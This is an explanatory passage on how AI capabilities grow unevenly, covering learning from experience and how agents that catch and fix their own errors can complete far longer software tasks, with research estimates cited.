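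All of this fits the possibility Chan and colleagues raise that AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. The recent record only partly supports Hanson, because skills have improved at very different rates, but the same models improved at many things without separate designs for each.

An AI with uneven abilities could also improve at many kinds of work at once if it gained one missing ability that had been holding them all back. Learning from experience may be such an ability, since an AI that had it could get better at most jobs by doing them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models played a complex board game over and over and showed little evidence of learning from their mistakes.

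Another candidate is the ability to notice and correct mistakes. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes how this has already transformed some software work. An agent writes tests, runs its program against them and keeps fixing whatever fails. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the task, it has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. If it catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, it has the same chance of finishing about 690 steps, and if it catches 99 out of 100, about 6,900. Each further improvement in catching errors adds more steps than the last.

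Redwood Research estimated that by March 2026, models could complete half of the software tasks that would take a person between a month and several years, provided the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. These tasks were about 20 times as long as the ones the models could manage in METR's broader set, whereas Redwood Research had expected them to be only four times as long. The gain depended on using a lot of computing power for repeated attempts.

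AI could make a similar leap across many fields if it became as good at spotting bad decisions as software tests are at catching bugs. Redwood Research finds that, so far, judgement is improving much more slowly than the ability to carry out tasks. AI research falls in between, because agents can easily check whether code runs faster, but usually not whether a research idea works.
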